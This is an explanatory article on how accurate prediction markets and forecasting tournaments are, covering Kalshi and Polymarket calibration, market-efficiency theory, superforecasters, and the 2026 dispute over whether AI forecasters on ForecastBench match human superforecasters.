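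They then measured how far these forecasts missed the published number, on average, in either direction. For headline consumer price inflation, the median Kalshi forecast on the day of release missed by 0.063 percentage points, against 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of professional forecasters. This difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, the Kalshi median missed by 0.080 points and the survey by 0.070. For unemployment, the misses were 0.107 and 0.109. The differences for core inflation and unemployment were not significant. Since Kalshi's traders can look up the Bloomberg figure before they trade, matching it is a modest achievement. Kalshi's larger advantage is that it provides a forecast every day for weeks before the Bloomberg figure exists.

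By the day of each Fed meeting, the interest rate decision that Kalshi's traders considered most likely was always correct, while futures on the federal funds rate missed by an average of 0.01 percentage points. Diercks and colleagues trace the difference to one meeting, in September 2024, when the Fed was choosing between a cut of a quarter point and one of half a point. Kalshi's traders leaned toward half a point and were right. The comparison also favors Kalshi because a single most likely outcome can be exactly right, while a futures price is an average of the possible rates and will be slightly off whenever two outcomes are plausible. Kalshi's own average also missed by 0.01 percentage points.

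Diercks and colleagues also checked calibration across the whole ladder. For each release, they calculated how much of the probability lay below the number that came out. If the probabilities are right, this share should be spread evenly between 0 and 100% over many releases. For interest rates and core inflation, it was close enough to even. For unemployment and headline inflation, low numbers came up slightly more often than prices implied, so prices somewhat overstated the chance of bad news. This would be expected if some traders pay extra for contracts that pay out in hard times, although the statistical evidence is borderline.

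### Overpriced long shots

The best-known distortion is the favorite–longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes tend to return less than bets on likely ones. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) assembles 1.2 billion Polymarket trades from November 2022 to April 2026 and compares prices with payouts. The table shows six of the paper's ten price groups, and the last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

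| Price range | Average price | Share that paid out | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 cents | 5.2 cents | 5.0% | −4.4% |
| 20–30 cents | 25.3 cents | 25.0% | −1.3% |
| 40–50 cents | 45.1 cents | 45.4% | +0.6% |
| 60–70 cents | 65.3 cents | 65.8% | +0.7% |
| 80–90 cents | 85.2 cents | 86.2% | +1.2% |
| 90–100 cents | 95.2 cents | 95.8% | +0.6% |

These prices are excellent forecasts, within one percentage point of the actual frequency in every group. But an error of a fifth of a cent matters to someone who paid only five cents. On Kalshi, 5-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time, according to jonbecker's summary of *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, which covers 72.1 million trades. That error of less than one percentage point costs buyers 16% of their stake on average. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) also found a clear bias in more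 than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, though prices became more accurate as closing approached. It describes the average losses on contracts under 10 cents as very large.

The size of the bias on Polymarket depends heavily on the averaging method. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades to calculate what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it to the end. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.35% of the total spent on them. When every contract counted equally, the loss was 6.3%. When they first grouped related contracts, such as those on each candidate in one election, and counted every group equally, long shots gained 4.1%. Returns tended to be worse in groups with many contracts and in those that attracted the most long-shot money.

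The estimated loss of 19.35% is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. An 8-cent contract that wins returns 1,150%, so a few heavily traded winners can change the total even in a data set this large. Returns on favorites can be estimated more precisely. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83% on the money spent, with an interval of 0.60% to 1.07%.

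Even the direction of the bias varies by subject. Long shots lost 46% of the money spent on them in politics and 13% in cryptocurrency markets. In sports they gained an estimated 18%, but the interval is too wide to show whether they gained or lost. Weather long shots lost 25% when each contract was weighted equally and gained 25% when each dollar was. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found the reverse bias in some betting on baseball and ice hockey, and that calibration in sports markets changes as the event approaches. Pooling results across subjects or times can therefore hide errors that cancel out. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) makes the same point about contracts on daily maximum temperatures, where cheap and expensive contracts can be wrong in opposite ways at different times before the day's peak.

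The bias may arise because people overestimate small chances or enjoy a bet with a large prize. Fees can also produce a version of it, as Whelan shows in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* If prices are exactly right and each buyer pays a one-cent fee, the buyer of a 5-cent contract loses 17% on average, while the buyer of a 95-cent contract loses only 1%. Traders may also avoid betting against long shots because doing so ties up most of a dollar until the outcome is known. But neither fees nor tied-up money explains the whole pattern on Polymarket. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured returns before fees and found losses even in markets that charged no fees. The losses were no smaller where the exchange let sellers put up less cash.

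### Position caps and thin trading

A cap on positions limits how far well-informed traders can move the price. If the price is an average of beliefs weighted by money, a PredictIt trader who could profitably stake $100,000 against a mistake has no more weight than anyone else who stakes the maximum of $850. Data from PredictIt's 2016 presidential market fit this account. Crane and Strumpf found that registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%, a much wider gap than they inferred on Kalshi, where the limit has reached $7 million per market. However, only 239 of the PredictIt traders had a recorded registration with either party. In 2024 PredictIt's average price for Trump was 53%, between the models' forecasts and the other markets' prices.

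PredictIt is distinguished by its high fees as well as its cap. Crane and Vinson found in earlier work that a trader following FiveThirtyEight in 2020 could have profited on PredictIt only from nearly certain outcomes, because fees and limits kept the prices of those contracts from rising close to $1. In Kalshi's political markets, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that larger trades are associated with more compressed prices, meaning prices too close to 50 cents. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that large traders correct small traders' errors.

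The last price of a thinly traded contract may predate important news. Diercks and colleagues found this problem mainly in Kalshi contracts on extreme values of inflation or interest rates. These contracts also cannot trade below one cent, so a contract on an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance is overpriced at least tenfold whenever it trades.

Yet a market that is expensive to trade in can still forecast well. Qin and Yang found that Polymarket contracts with wider gaps between buying and selling prices had better Brier scores, and suggested that specialists dominate such markets. Those contracts may instead have been on easier questions. We can't tell which explanation is right from Brier scores unless another forecaster has answered the same questions, as FiveThirtyEight did for the House.

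## Checking whether any profit is left for skill

In 2024, FiveThirtyEight's House forecasts were more accurate than Kalshi's prices and profitable to trade on. In a busier market, well-informed traders may already have corrected such pricing errors and taken the profit. Economists have worked out how far this trading can correct prices and who pays for it.

### Why good anticipation makes price changes unpredictable

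A contract that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads twice in a row should cost 25 cents before the first toss. After that toss, the price goes to either 50 cents or zero with equal chances, so the average is still 25 cents. Everyone knows the price is about to move by 25 cents, but nobody can profit from this because nobody knows the direction.

Paul Samuelson proved a general version in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, for futures, which are agreements to trade a commodity on a later date at a price fixed now. *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Delcey, 2019) sets out the argument. On the delivery date, the futures price must equal the commodity's ordinary price, or traders could buy in one market and sell in the other for a guaranteed profit. Nobody knows that ordinary price in advance, so Samuelson assumed that competition pushes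 the futures price to its expected value, given what traders know at the time. Tomorrow they will know more and the futures price will change. But if they expected, on average, to raise their estimate tomorrow, they would already have a reason to raise it today. The expected change in the futures price is therefore zero.

Mathematicians call a sequence like this a martingale. It is less restrictive than a random walk, in which every step has the same distribution. In the coin example, the size of the next move is predictable even though its direction isn't. A price at 50 cents will next move up or down by 50 cents, while a price at zero will stay there.

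The theorem applies to people who know no more than the price reflects. Someone who knows more can still tell which way the price is likely to move. Samuelson also assumed that traders know the relevant probabilities. In a passage that Delcey quotes, he warned that the result doesn't prove that real markets work well or that successful speculators deserve their gains.

### Efficient with respect to what?

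Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, sorted tests of efficiency into three grades, according to the information that the price is supposed to reflect.

| Grade | Information | Example for an election contract |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Past prices | A rule for buying after the price falls |
| Semi-strong | All public information | Published polls and forecasts |
| Strong | Private information too | A campaign's unpublished polls |

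A price passes a given grade of efficiency if trading on the information that grade covers earns no more than the normal return for the risk. Polymarket buyers earned 0.83% on contracts costing 90 cents or more. If some of that return remains after fees and the cost of waiting for the payout, it is evidence against even the weak grade, because the trading rule uses only the price. Trading on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts tests the semi-strong grade, because the forecasts are public.

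Fama reviewed the evidence on share prices and found nothing important against the weak and semi-strong forms of market efficiency, and only a little against the strong form. But he called full efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true. Researchers testing share prices have to assume what the normal return is, so an apparent profit may just be payment for a risk that the assumption left out. Event contracts are easier to test because they pay exactly $1 or nothing, though interest and risk still matter.

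Disagreement among traders makes a market inefficient in Fama's sense only if some of them can consistently evaluate the information better than the price reflects it.

### Why the price has to stay a little wrong

Fama listed free information among the conditions that together are enough to make prices efficient. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that free information is also necessary. In their model, an asset's payoff has one part that traders can learn by paying for research and another that nobody can learn. Traders differ only in whether they pay. Those who don't pay can still see the price, and they know from long experience how it relates to the payoff.

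Suppose that only research moves the price. When the researchers find good news they buy, the price rises, and everyone else infers the news from the price without paying for the research. Each researcher is too small to affect the price, so each would do better to stop paying and read the price instead. But if they all stop, the price no longer reflects any news, and anyone who resumes the research can make money from it. So the first situation can't last, and the second can last only if research costs more than it would earn the only person doing it.

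A stable outcome requires something else to move the price, and Grossman and Stiglitz use random changes in the asset's supply. A high price might then mean good news or just a shortage, and people who see only the price can't tell which. On average, the researchers buy when the asset is too cheap and sell when it is too expensive. As more people take up research, the price reveals more and each researcher gains less, until the gain just covers the cost. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

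Solving their equations shows how much the price reveals. The squared correlation between the price and what the research would show is

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where 1 would mean that the price reveals everything. Here c is the cost of research, a measures how averse traders are to risk, and n compares the two parts of the payoff, dividing the variance of the part that research reveals by the variance of the rest. For traders about as cautious as Kelly bettors, ac is roughly the cost of research as a share of their wealth. If research resolves half the variance, so that n = 1, a cost of 1% of wealth gives a figure of 0.98. A cost of 5% gives 0.89, and 10% gives 0.78. Prices should be nearly right on questions that are cheap to research and less reliable on expensive ones.

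The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. More noise hides the researchers' trades better, but this attracts more researchers, and in this model the two effects on the price cancel exactly. Grossman and Stiglitz could show this only for one type of attitude to risk and for normally distributed payoffs. Still, the result suggests that an influx of uninformed bettors need not make a price worse for long.

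The model also assumes that everyone is equally good at reading prices, which isn't true of people in the laboratory. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets*, showed participants the trading records of earlier experimental markets and asked them to work out what the asset was worth. Its value was 50, 240 or 490, and the traders between them had enough information to know which. Intelligence helped when the earlier prices had been close to the true value. When prices had been far off, people with manipulative personalities did better, which fits the researchers' prediction that such people would be less inclined to take prices at face value. Experience made no detectable difference. The participants only made forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have made money by trading on them.

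### Who takes the losing side

Researchers can make money only if someone else loses it, and it is hard to see why another careful trader would take the other side of their trades. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives an example in which two people consider a $1 even-odds bet on whether an event will happen. There are five possible situations, and each person can only partly tell them apart.

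| Situation | How likely | Chance of the event | The Yes bettor knows it is | The No bettor knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true situation is 3. The Yes bettor, knowing only that it is 3 or 4, puts the chance of the event at 67%. The No bettor, knowing only that it is 2 or 3, puts it at 33%. Both think the bet favors them, so both accept if they think no further.

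If each bettor asks why the other is willing to bet, the agreement breaks down. In situation 1, the No bettor knows that the event is likely and refuses. A Yes bettor who has narrowed it down to 1 or 2 should realize that the No bettor will accept only in situation 2, where the chance is just 25%, and should refuse too. For the same reason, a No bettor who has narrowed it down to 4 or 5 should refuse, because the Yes bettor will accept only in situation 4, where the event is likely. Both could still accept only in situation 3, where the chance is 50%. Neither expects to gain from that bet, so anyone even slightly averse to risk will decline.

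Milgrom and Stokey prove a general version of this result. They assume that traders are averse to risk, have already made every exchange that benefits them all, and agree on how to interpret evidence. They also assume it is common knowledge that any trade is acceptable to everyone involved, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. Under these conditions, new private information gives traders no reason to trade. Prices in this model can still move, and can even come to reflect everything the traders know, without anyone profiting from that knowledge.

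Since people do trade heavily on real exchanges, some of these conditions must fail. Dow and Gorton explain in a survey that economists introduced noise traders to solve such no-trade results. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, one insider knows what an asset is worth, noise traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sees only the total of all their orders. The market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value given that total and so breaks even on average, which means the insider's average profit comes from the noise traders. Trading heavily enough to bring the price almost to the true value would leave the insider little profit, so the insider trades less.

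In Kyle's model, a single round of trading halves the variance in the market's estimate of the asset's value. The insider's expected profit equals the noise traders' expected loss. If the noise traders trade twice as much, the insider's trades and expected profit also double, and the price is as accurate as before.

In the 1986 essay *Noise*, Fischer Black suggested that some of these traders like trading, while others mistake noise for information. He added that it is often unclear who belongs to which group, so people who believe they are more accurate than others can't rule out that they are noise traders. On a prediction market, the losing side might also include fans backing their team and people buying recession contracts as insurance.

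### What the market pays for

How much a good forecaster earns depends on how much casual bettors lose and on how many others are competing for that money. Suppose casual bettors lose $10,000 in total on a question that costs $500 to research. Twenty people can do the research, split the $10,000 equally and break even. If one of them can do equally good research for $100, that person keeps $400. If a new tool then lets everybody do it for $100, a hundred people can split the money and nobody makes a profit, although their forecasts are as good as before. In practice, casual bettors would probably also lose less as the market price became more accurate, which would leave even less to share.

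In equilibrium, then, trading profits just cover the cost of research, except for people with a skill that others can't supply as cheaply. Accuracy alone earns nothing, since anyone who copies the market price is as accurate as the market but has no reason to trade. Even a fund manager with scarce skill may not make money for every investor, since investors can compete away the manager's returns.

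### When the payoff is years away

A forecaster who finds a mistake in a market price may be unable to profit from it. Suppose a contract costs 90 cents, has a 95% chance of paying a dollar, and settles in two years. The buyer expects to make 5 cents on 90, a return of about 2.7% a year. A safe bond paying 4% a year would turn the same 90 cents into 97.3 cents. The contract beats the bond only if the buyer can sell early at a better price. That requires other people to correct the mistake, but they can also expect to earn more from the bond if they hold the contract until it settles.

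At a safe return of 4%, buying Yes makes sense only below 87.8 cents. Buying No, which is worth 5 cents, makes sense only below 4.6 cents, when Yes is above 95.4. Between those two Yes prices, nobody has a reason to trade on the true chance and hold to the end. Nearly all of that range lies below 95 cents because a Yes contract ties up much more money than a No contract. The same reasoning applies in reverse to unlikely events, so long waits should push prices toward 50 cents.

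*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews the evidence and adds a simulation. In 2013, Page and Clemen found the predicted pattern in a study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former exchange. In markets with more than 100 days left, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Maresca suggests that much of this error may reflect how little anyone knows about distant events, but that isn't a complete explanation, because a price that reflects little information can still be well calibrated.

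In the simulation, ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2 each started with $10,000 and traded a contract on an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. Each trader privately saw 200 random draws with that same chance of success. When the event was four days away, the final price missed the true chance by an average of 2.0 percentage points. When it was two years away, and the traders could earn 8% safely or an expected 20% in a riskier investment, the average miss was 2.8 points. An extension of the standard theory had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Participation changed much more, with the share of wealth held in contracts falling from 75% to 17%.

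The price may have stayed accurate because the traders were well informed. Someone who has seen 200 draws, each with a 5% chance of success, will typically estimate that chance to within a couple of percentage points, so even a few active traders can set a good price. On a real question where each person knows only a little, losing most of the money could reduce accuracy more.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket did so in September 2025. Maresca puts the rates at 3.25% and 4%. In the simulation, paying the safe rate on positions raised the share of wealth in two-year contracts to 62% and reduced the average miss to 2.1 points. In the 90-cent example, 4% interest would raise the buyer's expected return to between 6% and 7% a year. The buyer could still lose the whole stake, and someone who could invest in stocks instead may want a higher return.

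### Being right too early, or about the wrong question

Traders who use other people's money face a further problem, which Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Suppose a fund buys a contract for 60 cents that is worth 70, and noise traders then push the price down to 45. The expected profit for a new buyer has risen from 10 cents to 25. But the fund's clients see a 25% loss, and they may reasonably wonder whether its manager was wrong. If they withdraw their money, the manager has to sell at 45 and takes a loss on a good bet. Managers who anticipate this will bet less, so they may do the least to correct prices when prices are furthest off.

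Buyers on Kalshi and Polymarket who use their own money are safer because they pay for a contract in full and can hold it until it settles. A trader who borrows to bet, or who sells borrowed shares or bonds, may have to close the position early.

Many correct forecasts concern questions that no exchange lists. An exchange earns little from a question that few people want to bet on, and it needs a result it can verify. Grossman and Stiglitz give another reason that some questions have no market. They consider adding to their model a second security that, like a standard prediction-market contract, pays $1 if the asset turns out to be worth more than expected and nothing otherwise. Traders who had done no research could then compare the two prices to work out what the researchers know, and the profit that paid for the research would disappear. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that there can't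 be a market for every possible outcome.

Traders can sometimes use an ordinary share in place of the missing contract. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) retells a case that the economist Armen Alchian noticed. Shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. Anyone who had guessed that they did could profit by buying the shares. This is only one case, however, and most questions don't have such a substitute.

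A contract that pays if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its buyer even if extinction is likely, so its price would be almost no guide to the risk. Chow and colleagues look for evidence on this risk, and on whether AI will soon transform the economy, in real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save, so either expectation should push rates up. In their model, a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds about three percentage points to the 30-year rate. The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They conclude that such AI was probably further off, or else that anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates. But that bet pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings, and Chow and colleagues accept that a sudden extinction would prevent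 this. Borrowing money to spend now avoids the problem, since it doesn't depend on the market correcting itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth takes different forms and that growth from AI need not raise rates, in which case a person could be right about AI and still lose money on the bet.

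## Scoring forecasters directly and against the price

A forecasting tournament rewards judgment without betting. The organizers ask people for probabilities and rank them by a score such as the Brier score once the outcomes are known. The sponsor pays for the prizes, so a good forecaster doesn't need someone to take the losing side of a bet. The organizers can ask about anything with a checkable answer, including questions no exchange would list.

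### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

Much of what researchers know about forecasting tournaments comes from work led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock was struck by how fundamentally the most respected analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going. He began collecting experts' forecasts and checking them against events, and published the resulting book in 2005. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the book's main finding, which was that education, professional experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with accuracy.

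From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. Over four seasons it asked them 482 questions, such as whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test before March 2014. Half the questions stayed open for 82 days or more.

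The project randomly assigned most volunteers to state probabilities on their own, state them in teams whose members could talk to one another, or trade contracts for play money. In the groups that stated probabilities, which researchers call prediction polls, a person's score on a question was their average Brier score over all the days it was open. Anyone who skipped a question received the group's average score on it. Everyone who made at least 25 forecasts got the same gift certificate, worth $150 in the first season and $250 later. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard, and the top 2% of each group were invited to become superforecasters the next season and work with others who had qualified.

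The project won the tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's own figures, in which it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

Any top 2% includes some people who were lucky, so the next season is a better test of skill than the one that qualified them. Atanasov and colleagues took the superforecasters chosen in the first three seasons and compared them with everyone else on 136 new questions in the fourth. The table shows the accuracy of each group's combined forecast. The researchers use a Brier scale from 0 to 2, so the table's figures are half of theirs.

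| | Superforecasters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Play-money market | 0.087 (122 people) | 0.108 (404 people) |
| Team poll | 0.078 (139 people) | 0.102 (430 people) |

The superforecasters' advantage was a little over 20%, although there were fewer than a third as many of them. Two of their ten teams, 24 to 28 people in all, would have been enough to beat all 430 ordinary members of the team poll. Working with other talented people doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap was nearly as large in the market, where everyone worked alone. Superforecasters were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, an ability that calibration alone doesn't measure, but as a group they weren't better calibrated.

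The advantage also lasted for individuals. In the third season, superforecasters with a year's experience in the role had an average score of about 0.086, compared with 0.098 for new ones who had qualified by forecasting on their own. A year of practice in a strong team could explain some of that difference.

### Markets against polls

The project ran markets and polls side by side on the same questions. In a 2017 paper, Atanasov and other members of the project reported that team polls had been more accurate than the play-money market. The polls were more accurate when the outcome was months away and about as accurate as the market in the last few weeks.

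That market used an order book, which works badly when few people are trading. In the third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either an order book or Hanson's automated market maker, and both groups traded on the same 147 questions. The market maker's prices were more accurate, scoring 0.106 to the order book's 0.123. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after a question opened. A year later, the project compared the market maker with team polls, and the polls' small lead in the table above was no longer statistically significant. The 2017 result therefore seems to reflect a weakness of thinly traded order books more than of markets in general. The comparison is sounder for ordinary forecasters than for superforecasters, most of whom either chose their own system or stayed with the kind they knew.

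Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed the remaining differences between the two groups by using the same people for both. Each of 535 randomly assigned traders had to estimate the event's probability before placing an order. The researchers then used a formula fitted to earlier seasons to combine these estimates, and compared the result with the market price on 113 questions. The scores are again halved.

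| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Average of the most recent fifth only | 0.125 |
| The same, with more weight on people with good records | 0.109 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Midpoint between that forecast and the market price | 0.105 |

The push away from 50% turns an average of 70% into about 84%. It helps because each person knows only part of what the group knows, so the average is too cautious. Whether a poll beats a market can depend on how the poll combines its answers, which may be why early figures quoted by AI Impacts showed the project's markets about 20% ahead of ordinary teams.

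The combined beliefs were not significantly more accurate than the price (p = 0.15), but the midpoint between the two was (p = 0.004), because its lead over the price varied less from question to question. So the traders knew something that their trading had not put into the price. This doesn't mean that any of them passed up an easy profit, because the formula needed the others' stated beliefs and past accuracy, which no trader could see. Prices were also the better forecast just before the outcome, when the gap between buying and selling offers was small. The traders used play money, so they lacked the financial incentive that a professional on Kalshi has to look for pricing mistakes.

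### Which system finds the talent

Among traders in Dana and colleagues' experiment who were active on at least 25 questions, those whose stated beliefs were more accurate tended to earn more play money, with a correlation of 0.55. Luck inflates this correlation somewhat, because someone who happened to lean the right way on a few questions would do better on both accuracy and earnings.

Market earnings predicted a person's rank in the following season less reliably than Brier scores in polls did. Atanasov and colleagues followed people who stayed in the same system but never reached the top 2%. The correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. One question can worsen a season's average Brier score only by a limited amount, but one large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's earnings for the year.

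People who became superforecasters by trading in markets were about as accurate the next season as those who had come from polls, when both groups worked in teams and had to state probabilities. Only 21 people had come from markets, too few to rule out a difference of several percent in either direction. Still, trading profits seem to have identified people who were good at forecasting and not just at trading.

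### What a prize for first place does to forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But a forecaster who wants to come first may do better by exaggerating. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event, one prize and two forecasters, here called Cara and Dev. Cara believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and Dev believes it has a 90% chance.

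If both report honestly, Dev has the better score whenever the event happens, and Cara wins only if it doesn't, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18. If Dev expects her to do this, he will report an even higher probability.

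The same prize gives Dev a reason to withhold information. Suppose his forecast is 90% because he has found a document that Cara hasn't seen. If he keeps it to himself and both report honestly, he expects to win 90% of the time. If he shows it to her and she moves to 90% too, they tie, and his chance drops to 50%, even though the average of their forecasts has improved.

These effects shrink as the number of questions grows, because a forecaster who exaggerates on all of them will be badly wrong on some. When *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* described the problem in 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus suggested in reply that more than 20 questions would probably be enough to make extreme forecasts a poor strategy. That looks optimistic for contests with many entrants. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on a college basketball tournament with more than 60 games.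 He said he modeled what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a single winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is 50% plus half the amount by which their Brier score beats the other's. If Cara believes 80% and Dev says 90%, her overall chance of winning is 50.5% if she says 80% and 49.4% if she says 95%, so exaggerating no longer helps her. But honesty raises her chance by only about one percentage point, and over a single event the prize goes almost at random. For a contest with many independent events, they propose a separate lottery for each, with the prize going to whoever wins the most lotteries.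 With enough events, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win.

The lottery doesn't encourage sharing, because the chances add up to 100% and anything that improves Cara's chance reduces Dev's. The Good Judgment Project dealt with this by also giving teams a joint score, so people had a reason to help their teammates, though not other teams.

Forecasters who choose their own questions can also improve their average by choosing easy ones. Someone who averages 0.16 can protect that average by skipping events with a chance between 20% and 80%, because even a person who knew the exact chances would average worse than 0.16 on such events.

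### The score of someone who copies the price

Scoring forecasters by how much more accurate they are than the market price makes hard and easy questions more comparable. Someone who copies the price scores exactly zero on every question, without knowing anything about it. A forecaster with an excellent Brier score may therefore have added nothing, or even made the price less accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped found, uses this method on ForecastBench, its running test of AI forecasters. Half the questions concern data series such as economic statistics. The other half, the market questions, come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Entrants see each market question's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. "Price" is used loosely here, since Manifold uses play money and Metaculus pools stated probabilities.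 Beating the price therefore isn't the same as beating people with money at stake.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (August 2026) calculated what a forecaster who simply copied the displayed market price would score on ForecastBench. The benchmark converts Brier scores into an index on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the price would score about 70.9. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 when they couldn't see the price and 68.1 when they could. So nearly all of their apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it unchanged.

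### The dispute over AI parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considered market questions the better test of judgment because they often concern one-off events, for which past data is less helpful.

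The evidence fits equality better than an AI lead, as the institute acknowledged. Its test for a difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the tests for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries gave values between 0.14 and 0.16. The data can't distinguish the two sides, but that doesn't establish that they are equally good.

A week later, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the original project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied with *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were in its view really data questions.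 It added that the AI systems might simply be copying the market prices they were shown, since the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

One reader of *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, thought the comparison was instead unfair to the model, because it set a single model against the median of a crowd. A crowd's median forecast usually beats most of its members. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines models.

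Dominus instead tested whether anyone had beaten the market price. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, needed because some of 527 entries will look good by luck. Before the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) had a clear lead. About two such results would be expected by chance among the entries that weren't clearly worse than the price. However, the institute and Good Judgment had named these two before Dominus saw the results, so their uncorrected p-values deserve some weight.

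The figure of 442 makes the entrants look worse than they were. Dominus describes it as the number who lost to the price they were shown, but the test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. That later price had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the displayed one, so an entrant who copied the displayed price would also have lost. Copying it would have scored 70.9 points, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than that, though this count makes no allowance for chance. No entry beat the newer price, but because that price was more accurate, this doesn't prove that nobody improved on the older one. A forecast close to the price isn't proof of copying either, since two good forecasts of the same event should be similar.

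The human result rests on a small sample. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. On those, their median scored 0.083 and the market 0.100. The 95% interval for the size of their lead runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so the true lead could be negligible or twice the estimate. None of the AI entries answered these questions, so comparing humans with machines requires assuming that a given lead over the market is equally hard to achieve on both sets of questions. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better against the market when the price is near 50 cents than when the outcome is almost settled, but adjusting for this barely changed the human score.

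The published index adds to the confusion because the benchmark recalculates it from all resolved market questions, so it can fall even when the forecasts haven't changed. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. The human forecasts and their lead over the market price were the same as before, but the index fell because the newer questions had been harder.

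The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026 but had apparently not published any results by early December. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans.

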